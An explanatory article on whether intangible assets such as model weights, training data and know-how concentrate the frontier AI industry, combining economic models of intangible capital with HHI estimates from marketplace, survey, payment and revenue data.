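# Intangible assets and concentration in frontier AI

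## What are intangible assets, and what is the argument that they concentrate AI?

An intangible asset is a productive asset without physical form, such as software, a database, a design or an organisation's know-how. A firm pays for it now and earns from it over several years, much as it does with a machine or a building. Frontier developers, the firms that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, depend heavily on such assets. A model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is a file of numbers that skilled staff produce from a large body of data. Some economists expect these assets to concentrate advanced AI in a few firms. Others reply that files and ideas are easy to copy, and expect rivals to keep catching up.

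### Three categories

Accountants have traditionally treated spending on research, staff training or branding as a running cost, like electricity. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2006), in *Intangible Capital and Economic Growth*, argued that much of it is investment. Their test comes from capital theory: spending is investment if it gives up consumption today in order to have more later. It makes no difference whether anyone can see the result, or whether the firm bought it or made it. They sorted the assets that pass into three categories:

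- computerised information, which is mostly software but includes databases
- innovative property, which covers scientific research and development (R&D) and also work with no laboratory behind it, such as a new film or a new financial product
- economic competencies, meaning brands, training specific to the firm, and the time managers put into strategy and reorganisation.

They estimated that American businesses invested about $1 trillion in these assets in 1999, roughly as much as in tangible ones, and that software made up less than 15 percent of it. Only about 60 percent of advertising passed their test, because some adverts, such as those for this week's sale, have no effect a year later. The scheme remains the standard one. *World Intangible Investment Highlights*, a report by the UN agency WIPO with data to 2025, uses it and estimates that more than 60 percent of intangible investment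 goes unmeasured.

AI falls into several of the categories. The international rules for national accounts now place it under computer software, according to the IMF's *AI data and the update of the system of national accounts*. Since 2025 they have also recommended counting a firm's own data as an asset, as the BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* explains. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, treat the training of a model as investment in software, data and R&D together. The skill of running an AI laboratory belongs with the economic competencies. But the paper's definition of AI capital also includes compute, meaning the chips and data centres that do the calculating, and these are tangible assets.

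### Training, weights and inference

A language model is a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, sometimes more than a trillion. To train it, a developer feeds it text, has it predict what comes next, and changes the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of words for weeks or months. Further training then rewards the model for solving problems and following instructions. The final numbers, called the model weights, determine what the model does. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. It uses chips and electricity every time but doesn't change the weights, so a system from 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did when it was released, as Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*.

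### Four properties

Haskel and Westlake (2018), in *Productivity and secular stagnation in the intangible economy*, give four properties that set intangible assets apart: scalability, sunkenness, spillovers and synergies.

An asset is scalable if a firm can use it to produce more without spending much more on the asset itself. Uber can serve more customers with the software it already has, while a local taxi firm has to buy more cars. If an AI developer's customers double, it copies the same weights onto more servers without training the model again. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but the developer still has to pay for the servers, so the cost of each extra answer is not negligible.

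A cost is sunk when the firm cannot recover it by selling the asset if the project fails. Haskel (2019), in *Capitalism without capital*, gives the example of a bankrupt logistics company whose creditors can sell its vans and warehouses but may find no buyer for its specialised software. Similarly, if a training run produces a disappointing model, the developer can use its chips for other work but cannot recover the money it spent on the run. Steelman (2018), in *From Industrial to Intangible*, finds this use of "sunk" slightly odd, since the problem is that the asset suits one firm and few others.

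Spillovers are benefits that other firms get from one firm's investment without fully paying for them. For example, after Apple released the iPhone, almost all smartphones came to look like it. The clearest example in AI is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. Other spillovers happen against the developer's will. A rival can train its model on the outputs of a better one to acquire some of its abilities (distillation), or it can hire the people who built the better model. Customers also learn, which can strengthen or weaken competition. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes public resources, which help a customer adapt a rival's model, from experience with one model family, which makes it cheaper to stay with that family.

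Synergy is the extra value that assets have when a firm uses them together. The iPhone combines Apple's R&D and design with its App Store, supply chains and brand. A commercial AI service combines assets in a similar way. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of Chinese open-weight models, counts the weights as one input among several, alongside the software that connects the model to tools, the capacity to serve customers and the contractual assurances customers want. A developer that publishes its weights does not give away the other inputs.

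Some assets have all four properties. Databases are one example, according to the economist Diane Coyle in The Productivity Institute's podcast episode *Restarting the Future* (2022). A book reviewer writing for the Cato Institute thought the list gave too little attention to network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. The criticism is fair if the aim is to explain large technology firms, but network effects depend at least as much on the users as on the asset.

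### What a developer owns, and who can copy it

*The Economics of Intangible Capital* (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2022) describes an intangible asset as information, which has to be stored in a medium such as a computer, a document or a person. Two properties follow from this. Non-rivalry in use means that a firm can use one asset in many places at once without using it up. Limited excludability means that the firm has difficulty stopping others from copying the asset or sharing in its returns. How far an asset has each property depends on the medium and on the law, so the paper lists the storage medium and legal protection for each type of asset. For example, software and databases are stored on computers and protected by copyright. Organisation capital is stored in key employees and manuals, and its owner relies on non-compete clauses and trade secrets to protect it. The table below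 lists the same information for the three main intangible assets of a frontier developer.

| Asset | Storage medium | How easily others can copy it | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Files on servers | Very easily for anyone who gets the files, since a copy works as well as the original. Customers who use the model over the internet never receive them | Trade secrets and contracts. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled |
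| Training data | Files and databases | Easily where the source is public. With difficulty for licensed data, user records and material made in-house | Copyright, which often belongs to outside authors and publishers. Contracts and trade secrets for the rest |
| Know-how | Employees, internal code and documents | Slowly and in part, mostly when staff change jobs | Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements, and patents on some methods. California does not enforce most non-compete clauses |

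Restricting access to a model's weights protects them at least as much as the law does. JD Supra's *AI as IP™ Framework*, a legal guide for small firms, advises them to keep ownership of their weights and to offer the model through a secure connection or a packaged installation instead of transferring the code. It also recommends patenting new model designs.

In slides for Luiss, a university in Rome, Coyle (2026) distinguishes knowledge capital, which a firm can write down and sell, from organisational capital, which is tacit and specific to the firm. Weights and data are knowledge capital, but much of a laboratory's know-how is organisational capital. Someone who steals the weights therefore gets a working model but not the ability to make the next one.

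### Measuring concentration

A market is concentrated when a few firms hold most of it. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage market shares. Suppose five developers have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent of revenue. Then

HHI = 40² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 1,600 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,750.

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and US agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also divides 10,000 by the index to get the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.6. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight. The leader in the example has two fifths of the market but contributes well over half of the index, while a merger of the two smallest firms would add only 100 points.

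The index depends on where one draws the market's boundary. Akimitsu cites work finding that concentration in American product markets rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014. A high score also does not prove that competition is weak, since efficient firms may have won more customers.

People who say that AI is concentrating may mean that only a few developers can stay at the frontier, that one of them will lead for a long time, or that the survivors will earn high profits. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

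A market can have few firms and no lasting leader. If the firms with 40 and 25 percent in the example swapped places every year, the HHI would stay at 2,750. Data from Zhang and colleagues show a similar pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many competing models. In the median week, the ten largest model versions took 88 percent of paid revenue, but the typical frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period. These figures are for model versions, and one developer may sell several. A market is winner-take-most only if one or two firms hold most of the revenue for a long time.

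Nor do few firms have to mean high profits, because two or three rivals with similar products can undercut one another. There is also an accounting trap. Haskel divides what a firm earns after wages into a normal return on its capital and "pure profit" above that. The normal return for a year is

annual cost of capital = price of the asset × (required rate of return + depreciation rate).

If a model cost $1 billion, investors require a 10 percent return, and the model loses 33 percent of its value a year, the rate Corrado and colleagues assumed for software, it must earn $430 million in the first year after wages and running costs before there is any pure profit. If it loses value faster, it must earn more. Crouzet and colleagues warn against looking only at those who succeed. With free entry, the expected gain from trying to create such an asset can be zero even though the successful earn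 a great deal, because others spent as much and failed.

### The argument, and where it is disputed

Versions of the case for concentration are common. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) describes "winner-take-all" incentives in frontier AI and traces them to training costs, scarce data and competition for talent. Akimitsu regards work by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, on economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent, as the most rigorous economics of this kind. Stated in terms of intangible assets, the argument goes:

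1. A developer's advantage lies in intangible assets.
2. These assets scale at low extra cost.
3. Rivals cannot cheaply copy them.
4. The advantage lasts long enough to finance the next one.
5. So a few firms will take most of the market.

The mechanism is a cycle. The firm with the best model can sell it to every customer and spread the cost of training over all of them. Because imitators have nothing as good to sell, the firm earns enough revenue to pay for a better model before its lead runs out. The conclusion is only about the number of firms. It does not cover whether the same firm stays ahead or whether any of them makes much money.

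Akimitsu's measurements count against premise 1, that the advantage is intangible. He finds far more concentration in chip packaging and in the machines that print chips than among model developers. Hardware also brings in more revenue by Bontadini and colleagues' estimates, at about $180 billion for AI chips in 2025 against roughly $40 billion for AI applications and model access combined. WIPO's *Key trends and insights* likewise attributes much of a recent revival in tangible investment to data centres, semiconductors and power systems. If chips are the scarce input, a few firms may still dominate, but the reason would be access to hardware.

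Premise 2, on scaling, is the least contested premise when applied to the model weights. Disagreement starts with the cost of inference, which grows with every request and which copying the weights does not remove.

Whether rivals can cheaply copy the assets (premise 3) is much more disputed, partly because of premise 2. If the owner can copy weights at almost no cost, so can a thief. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that open-weight models remain close to the best closed ones and match them on several valuable tasks at much lower prices. But it also found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, reached frontier capability without offering a clear economic advantage, after accounting for its speed and the amount of text it generates. Copying can also help leading firms, which in Haskel and Westlake's view are unusually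 good at absorbing other firms' ideas because they already own the assets that make those ideas useful.

Whether the advantage lasts (premise 4) depends largely on the asset. Zhang and colleagues find that a frontier version loses 96 percent of its revenue share in a year, mostly to newer versions from rivals. The capability that a developer carries into its next versions fades more slowly, by roughly 40 to 50 percent a year. Their data cover buyers on OpenRouter, who can switch most easily because they only have to edit one line of text to change models. Large companies with negotiated contracts do not appear in the data and probably switch more slowly.

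## Why would intangible assets concentrate an industry, and have they done so?

Economists were asking whether intangible assets concentrate industries long before companies sold access to language models. They wanted to explain why, since the 1980s, the largest American firms had gained market share, fewer new firms were opening, and productivity growth had fallen back after a burst between about 1996 and 2005. Several suspected that software and other intangible assets were responsible. They built models to work out when an asset that can be used everywhere at once makes its owner large, and when copying by other firms prevents this.

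### One firm and its asset

*A Model of Intangible Capital* (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2022) studies the trade-off for a single firm. The owner first invests in an intangible asset, then chooses how many product lines, places or market segments to use it in (the firm's span), and then produces. The model is easiest to follow backwards from production, because the owner has to anticipate the later choices when deciding how much to invest.

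At the production stage the firm has an asset of size N and a span of x lines. It also rents machines, and a machine on one line is unavailable to the others. The intangible asset is less constrained. A number ρ (rho) between 0 and 1 measures its non-rivalry, and when all lines are alike, each has the use of

N ÷ x^(1−ρ).

If ρ is 0, the asset behaves like a machine, and four lines get a quarter of it each. If ρ is 1, all four get the whole of it. If ρ is 0.5, they get half each, so the firm gets twice as much use from the asset as it would with one line. Intermediate values are realistic. For example, a company that installs its inventory system in a new warehouse has to send some of the people who understand the system, and the warehouses they leave may run a little worse.

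The total value the firm produces is

V = A × N × x^ρ,

where A depends on the cost of renting machines. Because N and x^ρ multiply each other, a better asset is worth more to a firm with a wide span, and a wider span is worth more to a firm with a better asset. This is how the model captures scalability. The more common account is that intangibles have high fixed costs and low marginal costs, but as Crouzet and colleagues point out, so does a nuclear power station.

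If nothing held the owner back, the best span would be infinite. What holds the owner back is limited excludability. The owner keeps only a share θ (theta) of the value, and the share shrinks as the firm expands:

θ = δ × e^(−δx).

The number δ (delta), also between 0 and 1, measures how hard it is to exclude others. The share shrinks partly because rivals imitate the firm. A firm that operates in more places shows its methods to more workers and customers, so rivals can copy those methods more easily, as Lyft did with Uber's ride-hailing app. The share also shrinks when a firm needs outside finance. Investors want rights over something definite, so a biotech start-up that needs their money to grow has to write its knowledge down in a patent and share the returns.

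The owner chooses x to make θ × V as large as possible, which gives

best span = ρ ÷ δ.

The best span for a firm increases with non-rivalry (ρ) and decreases as excludability weakens (a higher δ). With ρ at 0.8 and δ at 0.2, the best span is four lines. If δ doubles, it drops to two.

More non-rivalry (a higher ρ) raises the owner's return only if ρ is greater than δ. For example, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the return by about 64 percent when δ is 0.2, but reduces it by about 14 percent when δ is 1. ρ is greater than δ exactly when the best span is more than one line. If the threat of copying confines the owner to one line, the asset's ability to work in many is of little use. In economists' terms, non-rivalry and excludability are complements, because each adds more to the return when there is more of the other.

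Excludability also affects how much owners initially invest in assets that scale well. They invest more when it is strong but may invest less when it is weak, even though such assets would benefit society most.

Crouzet and colleagues also conclude that weaker excludability generally reduces investment. Their formula for θ doesn't quite imply this, because δ sets both the owner's initial share and how fast it shrinks, and a higher δ raises the initial share. With θ = e^(−δx) instead, an owner who never expands keeps everything, and investment does fall as δ rises. The best span and the condition on ρ stay the same.

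*Intangible Capital, Firm Scope, and Growth* (Eberly, Crouzet and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from one firm to a whole economy, which is necessary to show how concentrated an industry becomes. In its model, an owner who expands has to share proprietary knowledge with managers, who can take it to competing ventures. When the technology for replicating intangible assets improves, firms widen their scope, concentration and profit shares rise, and fewer firms enter. Managers also capture a larger part of each firm's value, so concentration and leakage can increase together rather than one rising at the expense of the other.

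Growth may also slow. In an earlier draft of *Intangible capital, non-rivalry, and growth*, Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues (2023) found that growth is usually fastest at an intermediate degree of non-rivalry. Copying spreads useful knowledge to new firms, but beyond some point the prospect of being copied discourages founders.

### Undercutting a better product

The firm in that model faces imitators but no established rival. De Ridder (2024), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, looks at how intangibles affect competition between firms. A firm in this model can spend money on software to reduce the labour that each unit of output takes. The spending is a fixed cost, since the firm pays the same amount however much it sells. To bring its marginal cost down to a fraction s of the original level, it must spend

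w × φ × (1/s² − 1),

where w is the wage. Halving the marginal cost therefore takes 3wφ, and cutting it to a quarter takes 15wφ. The number φ (phi) is low for firms that are good at using software and high for others. De Ridder bases this difference on studies of how firms use information technology. One of them found that European workplaces get more out of it when they have American owners, and that they improve after an American firm takes them over. This suggests that the skill belongs to the firm, since anyone can buy the computers.

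Firms compete by inventing better versions of one another's products. In the standard model of this kind, the firm with the best version takes the market. Here the incumbent can respond by cutting its price. Each firm has a break-even price, the lowest at which it could cover its costs, software included, if it had the market to itself. A newcomer wins only if

quality of new version ÷ quality of old version > newcomer's break-even price ÷ incumbent's break-even price.

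Suppose the newcomer breaks even at $100 and the incumbent at $90. The newcomer's version then has to be more than 11 percent better to win customers. In De Ridder's calibration for the United States, the average improvement is 6 percent, and on the distribution he assumes, about 85 percent of newcomers would not improve the product enough. Their better products never reach customers, and later inventors cannot build on them. Writing for the research network CEPR, De Ridder calls such incumbents "untouchable". Other firms foresee this and put less effort into entering.

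The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that firms differ in their skill with software, because if they all improved together, profits and growth would both rise. The second is that the software does not spill over much to competitors. De Ridder argues that firms usually customise their software and rarely patent it, whereas the results of research and development pass to the next inventor.

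To see how large the effect could be, De Ridder fitted the model to American listed firms and to almost all French firms, then introduced a small group of new firms with lower software costs. In the American version, this group makes up 7.9 percent of new firms and has software costs 26 percent below those of other firms. In the French version, it makes up 4.4 percent and has costs 17 percent lower. The table compares the model's long-run changes with the actual changes, mostly between 1980 and 2016 in the United States and between 1994 and 2016 in France.

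| Change, in percentage points | US, model | US, actual | France, model | France, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs as a share of total costs | +10.6 | +10.6 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Share of firms that are new | −4.6 | −5.8 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Average markup of price over marginal cost | +14.6 | +27 | +5.6 | +11 |
| Annual productivity growth | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.3 |

De Ridder chose the size and advantage of the skilled group to match the top two rows, so only the markups and productivity growth test the model. The model accounts for about half of the rise in markups in each country and a third of the American slowdown, but very little of the French one. The evidence for the cost mechanism is mixed. Firms that spend more on software have higher fixed costs in both countries. An American firm with 10 percent more software spending relative to revenue has fixed costs about 0.9 percent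 higher relative to revenue, but the difference falls to about 0.2 percent when De Ridder follows the same firm over time.

### Spreading into more markets

In *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022), the better product always wins, but it may not earn much. Some firms are permanently more efficient than others at running their operations. Each firm can sell many products, but its overhead cost rises with the square of the number, so even the most efficient firm eventually stops expanding. If information technology lowers the cost of overhead, every firm would like to add products, but efficient firms do most of the expanding because they earn more from each extra product.

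This can last only if their advantage is hard to copy. Aghion and colleagues give Walmart and Amazon as examples. Competitors can inspect a better product and build on it, but they have had much more trouble reproducing these companies' logistics.

The effect on newcomers works through prices. The firm with the best version of a product sets its price just low enough to keep the second-best firm out. In the model's calibration, each new version is about 25 percent better than the last, and efficient firms are about 18 percent more productive than the rest. An efficient firm can charge 47 percent above its marginal cost if its closest rival is inefficient. If both firms are the same type, the markup is 25 percent. But an inefficient firm that invents a better product and faces an efficient rival can charge only 5 percent above marginal cost. Its profit before overhead is about 5 percent of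 sales, compared with 20 percent against an inefficient rival. As efficient firms spread, inventors are more likely to face one, so they invest less.

As a result, the average markup in the economy can rise even while each firm's own markups fall, because sales shift towards firms with high markups. This unusual combination also appears in American data. An industry can therefore become more concentrated while its leaders face stiffer competition from each other.

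In 1987, the 20 largest firms in an average American industry had 45.9 percent of sales, across manufacturing, trade and services. By 2012, the top firms' share had grown by 12.1 points. In the calibrated model, a 19 percent fall in overhead costs would produce this rise and explain 0.25 points of a 0.42-point decline in long-run annual growth. A 4 percent increase in the efficiency gap would produce the same rise in concentration. Aghion and colleagues chose both numbers to match the rise, so the calibration shows that a modest technological change could have been enough, but not which change took place or whether either did.

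### Slower learning by followers

A rival explanation is that less knowledge spreads from leading firms to those behind them. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates use a model in which laggards can catch up by learning from their industry's leader. They compared several possible causes of the American trends and found that a decline in this diffusion of knowledge was the dominant one. When less knowledge reaches followers, the technological gap widens, so firms far behind have less reason to invest in catching up and the leader has less reason to fear them. *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) claims that slower diffusion can account for most of the trends.

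Akcigit and Ates support this with patent data. Patenting has become more concentrated in the firms that already hold the most patents, and patents have changed, especially since 2000, in ways that suggest leaders use them heavily to keep knowledge from spreading. A summary of their work by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago adds that a large firm may buy a promising patent and leave the technology unused. This evidence is suggestive, since a firm may also accumulate patents simply by doing more research.

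The explanation is compatible with De Ridder's, in which undercutting is one reason laggards' research has become less productive. But it doesn't require intangible assets to have any special effect, because the cause could be patent law or how leading firms use it. In *Accounting for intangibles*, Schwartz (2023) makes a similar objection to Haskel and Westlake. He argues that knowledge earns a profit only when someone has the legal right to exclude others from it, so property rights, rather than intangibility itself, concentrate profits.

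Schwartz's figures give some reason to doubt that profits are unusually concentrated in the age of intangibles. Between 1950 and 1980, 27 car and oil companies took 16.3 percent of the profits of more than 7,700 profitable listed American firms, so businesses built on factories and oil wells could evidently concentrate profits too. Between 1992 and 2018, 30 companies in pharmaceuticals, software, electronics and branded goods took 11.4 percent, among more than 17,000 firms. Inequality of profits across all the firms was slightly higher in the later period, which Schwartz attributes largely to finance. His legal explanation also has limits. He mentions that Meta copied Snapchat's main features after Snapchat's owner refused to sell, a case in which weak legal protection against copying helped the larger firm.

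### Did industries with more intangibles become more concentrated?

On the whole, intangible assets have concentrated industries. Crouzet and Eberly found in *Understanding Weak Capital Investment* that industry leaders accounted for the rise in intangible capital in the American economy since 2000. According to De Ridder's summary of their results, leading listed firms gained both market power and productivity from it. Customers lose from market power but may gain from a more productive supplier.

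Bajgar, Criscuolo and Timmis at the OECD found that concentration increased more in sectors that invested heavily in intangibles, using data from the United States, Japan and 11 European countries for 2002 to 2014. James Bessen found a similar relationship between information technology and concentration across American industries. He emphasised proprietary systems, the software that a company builds for its own use, and argued that their scalability favours firms that are already large.

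None of this shows that intangibles cause concentration, because a firm that has grown for some other reason can afford more software, and an industry with large firms will then show high intangible investment. Intangibles also aren't mainly an asset of large firms. In *Intangible Intensity*, Eisfeldt, Hartman-Glaser and colleagues (2026) measured them from managers' descriptions of company spending and found that the most intangible-intensive firms are smaller and younger, and invest heavily in research and staff. *The Intangible Gap* likewise found that smaller listed firms have more intangible capital relative to physical capital than larger ones, and that the difference has grown dramatically.

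The type of asset seems to explain much of the conflict. In the data of Eisfeldt and colleagues, firms that depend on research look like young challengers, while those that depend on organisation are large incumbents with many physical assets. Keskin's *Firm Scope and Innovation* separates transferable intangibles such as patents and software, which benefit other firms too, from embedded ones such as organisation and brands, which mainly benefit their owner. De Ridder instead assumes that software spills over little, but both can be right about different software. Every competitor can buy a program on general sale, whereas a retailer's own logistics system is of little use without the organisation around it. Bessen's emphasis on proprietary systems fits this distinction.

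### Which market became more concentrated?

A more basic objection is that the studies look at the wrong markets. National statistics group firms into broad industries, but customers choose between particular products, often close to home. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one bookshop. The HHI is 10,000 in every town, and 1,000 nationally because each shop has a tenth of national sales. A chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half of the trade. The national HHI rises to

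50² + 10 × 5² = 2,750,

while in each town it falls to 50² + 50² = 5,000. Every reader has gained a choice, although the national figure has nearly tripled.

Something like this seems to explain the gap between national and local trends in the United States mentioned earlier. *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2021) found that local concentration fell when one of an industry's largest firms opened a new site. *Concentration in Product Markets* (Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang, 2021) defined markets as narrowly as a competition authority would, by which products consumers regard as substitutes. It found that concentration in the median market had fallen since 1994, though many of these markets remained highly concentrated.

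These findings weaken the claim that intangibles have reduced competition, but they fit the models fairly well. In Aghion and colleagues' theory, efficient firms grow by entering markets that others used to hold. They cite Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg, who documented large firms in retail, wholesale and services expanding into more places. The models' clearest prediction is that successful firms will operate in more markets. Hoberg and Phillips, in *Scope, Scale, and Concentration*, found that American firms have widened their scope over the past 30 years, mainly through acquisitions and research, and that ordinary concentration ratios do not capture the change. A company may therefore become much more important to the economy without dominating any one market.

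The competition economists Carl Shapiro and Chad Syverson warn against inferring market power from concentration, because concentration also rises when customers get better at comparing prices. High stock market valuations are also hard to interpret. In *Rents and Intangible Capital*, Crouzet and Eberly separated the value of the intangibles that firms own from the value of their excess profits. They found that intangibles explain a significant part of the gap between valuations and investment, especially in fast-growing sectors.

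### What carries over to AI

The model of Crouzet and colleagues applies fairly directly to AI. Model weights are close to the case where ρ is 1, so the best span would be about 1 ÷ δ, and the developer's size would depend almost entirely on how well it can exclude others. The one assumption that doesn't carry over is that a firm can rent as much physical capital as it wants at a constant price. A developer that cannot get enough chips will stay smaller than the formula implies, however good its weights are.

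The link between span and copying may also be weaker in frontier AI than in retailing, because a developer can add customers without sharing its weights, though distillation is still possible.

De Ridder's mechanism fits AI less well. It concerns spending that makes a product cheaper to supply, whereas AI developers train new models largely to improve quality, and in De Ridder's theory the challenger is the firm with the better product. The closest equivalent to his software is the code and experience that let a developer answer requests with fewer chips. A developer with a large advantage there could undercut a rival with a somewhat better model. De Ridder's firms also pay a fixed cost to lower their other costs, while AI developers may have to keep raising their spending on quality as the market grows, as in John Sutton's theory of sunk costs.

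Aghion and colleagues' account seems to fit frontier AI better. A general-purpose model reduces the cost of entering new lines of business, such as programming tools or customer service, so an efficient developer has good reason to expand into them. But Aghion and colleagues' result requires an efficiency advantage that lasts indefinitely. Walmart had decades to demonstrate one, but no AI developer has existed long enough to do so. A few years of good results could reflect either a lasting skill or a run of successful projects.

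Local markets complicate the American evidence, but they matter less in frontier AI. A developer can serve customers in most countries from the same weights, so smaller rivals are not protected in the way an independent bookshop is when a chain has not yet reached its town. How the product market is defined still matters, because a developer with a small share of all AI spending might have most of the spending on one kind of tool.

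The timing of these findings is the hardest part to apply to frontier AI. The American rise of 12.1 points took 25 years, in industries whose products and main firms were already established. That is about half a point a year, which would be impossible to see in a market where shares move by more than that in a month. In De Ridder's simulation, when the skilled newcomers first appear, more firms enter and productivity growth speeds up for about eight years. Entry declines only later, once the successful newcomers have become incumbents. One would therefore expect many entrants and rapid progress in a young industry whether or not it is going to concentrate.

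## How concentrated is frontier AI now?

Estimates of concentration among AI developers differ by more than a factor of three. The HHI is about 1,150 for usage on one online marketplace, about 2,830 in a survey of corporate buyers, and about 4,000 for the revenue of AI start-ups. Whether AI is above or below the US threshold of 1,800 therefore depends on which market is measured.

### From models to chips

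Akimitsu calculated the index for each stage of the AI supply chain, with values as of July 2026.

| Stage | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models on OpenRouter | 19% (largest firm) | 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three largest firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
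| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography, which prints the chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

One firm also supplies about 86 percent of AI chips, which would give an HHI of at least 7,396. Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on the most competitive part of the chain.

The figures for chips are hard to dispute, since nobody else makes ASML's machines. The figure for models is much less reliable, and Akimitsu labels it a proxy. With the survey or revenue figures below in its place, model development would look more concentrated than cloud computing and perhaps about as concentrated as memory, but still far less concentrated than packaging.

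OpenRouter's data leave out most of the market, including people who use a chatbot through its own app and companies that buy directly from a developer or cloud provider. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using the data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it. They found OpenRouter's users and selection of models limited, and its figures skewed towards models that customers cannot easily reach elsewhere. Its customers can also switch developers very easily, so one would expect them to buy from many.

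A developer's share of usage can also differ from its share of spending. Suppose one developer handles 20 percent of the text on a marketplace and charges $10 per million words, while everyone else charges $1. That developer receives 71 percent of the revenue. A usage index will make a market look fragmented if most of the revenue goes to expensive models that handle a minority of the text.

### What companies buy

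The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures has published estimates of American companies' spending on models since 2023. For the latest, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, surveyed 495 decision-makers about how they divided their AI workloads between models. They weighted the answers by the scale of each application and compared the results with published revenue. They put Anthropic at 40 percent, OpenAI at 27 and Google at 21, and Aigazine gives Meta's share as 8. Then

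HHI = 40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834.

The missing 4 percent could add at most 16 points. Menlo's share figures for earlier dates allow the same calculation. They come from NBC Miami, Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), and Willison (2024), who quotes Menlo's 2024 report.

| Share of company spending, % | 2023 | 2024 | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
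| OpenAI | 50 | 34 | 25 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| Google | 7 | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| Meta | 16 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Mistral | 6 | 5 | not given | not given |
| Cohere | 3 | 3 | not given | not given |
| HHI | 2,994 | 2,166 | 2,130 | 2,834 |

The index fell by more than a quarter and then rose almost to its starting point, but with a different company in the lead.

A rival survey puts OpenAI first instead. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies for the venture capital firm a16z and found that OpenAI had about 56 percent of the companies' spending on models. That share alone puts the HHI above 3,100. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, the executives expected OpenAI to have 53 percent in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18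 percent each. Those shares would give an HHI of 3,457.

Menlo has disclosed that it invested in Anthropic, and a16z that it invested in OpenAI. Each firm's survey found the company it had backed ahead. The surveys also cover different buyers, which could explain much of the gap between their results. Menlo's market shares are for models that companies build into their own software, and its estimates include start-ups. It counts subscriptions such as ChatGPT Enterprise separately, as applications. The a16z survey covered only companies with revenue of at least $500 million and left out AI coding start-ups, which are likely to favour Anthropic. Its respondents weren't chosen at random.

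In both surveys, the leader depends on the task. In a16z's survey, OpenAI leads in general chatbots and customer support, while Anthropic leads in software development and data analysis. Menlo estimates Anthropic's share of coding at 54 percent and OpenAI's at 21 percent, which implies an HHI of at least 3,357. If companies that want a coding model wouldn't accept a good customer-service model instead, coding is a separate market, and it is more concentrated than company spending as a whole.

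Payment records avoid some of these problems. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, can see which AI companies its customers pay. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of them paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, as Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had 6.3 percent, up 2.2 points in a month. These aren't market shares, because a firm can pay several developers. Only 56.8 percent of the firms paid for any AI at all, so at least

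44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6 percent

must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. That is half of all the firms that bought AI.

Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), but it leans towards technology companies and misses large companies that manage their spending through other providers (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). The percentages also give a small firm with one subscription the same weight as a firm that spends millions, even though 1 percent of businesses in Kharazian's data account for 80 percent of the money OpenAI and Anthropic receive.

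### What developers earn

In May 2026, The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* reported that 34 AI start-ups together earned about $80 billion a year, and that Anthropic and OpenAI earned 89 percent of it. Their share had risen by 4.5 percentage points in six months, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026). MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* cites The Information as saying that Anthropic had about half of the total, which leaves about 39 percent for OpenAI. The HHI is then roughly 50² + 39², or 4,021.

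However, start-ups are an odd group to treat as a market. The count leaves out listed companies such as Google and Microsoft, as Hwang notes in DigitalToday. Google is one of the leaders' main rivals. If it earned $20 billion a year from its models, a figure used here only for illustration, adding it would reduce the shares of Anthropic and OpenAI to about 40 and 31 percent and the HHI to just under 3,000. The count also includes companies that build on other firms' models. When such a company pays Anthropic out of its own revenue, the same money appears twice.

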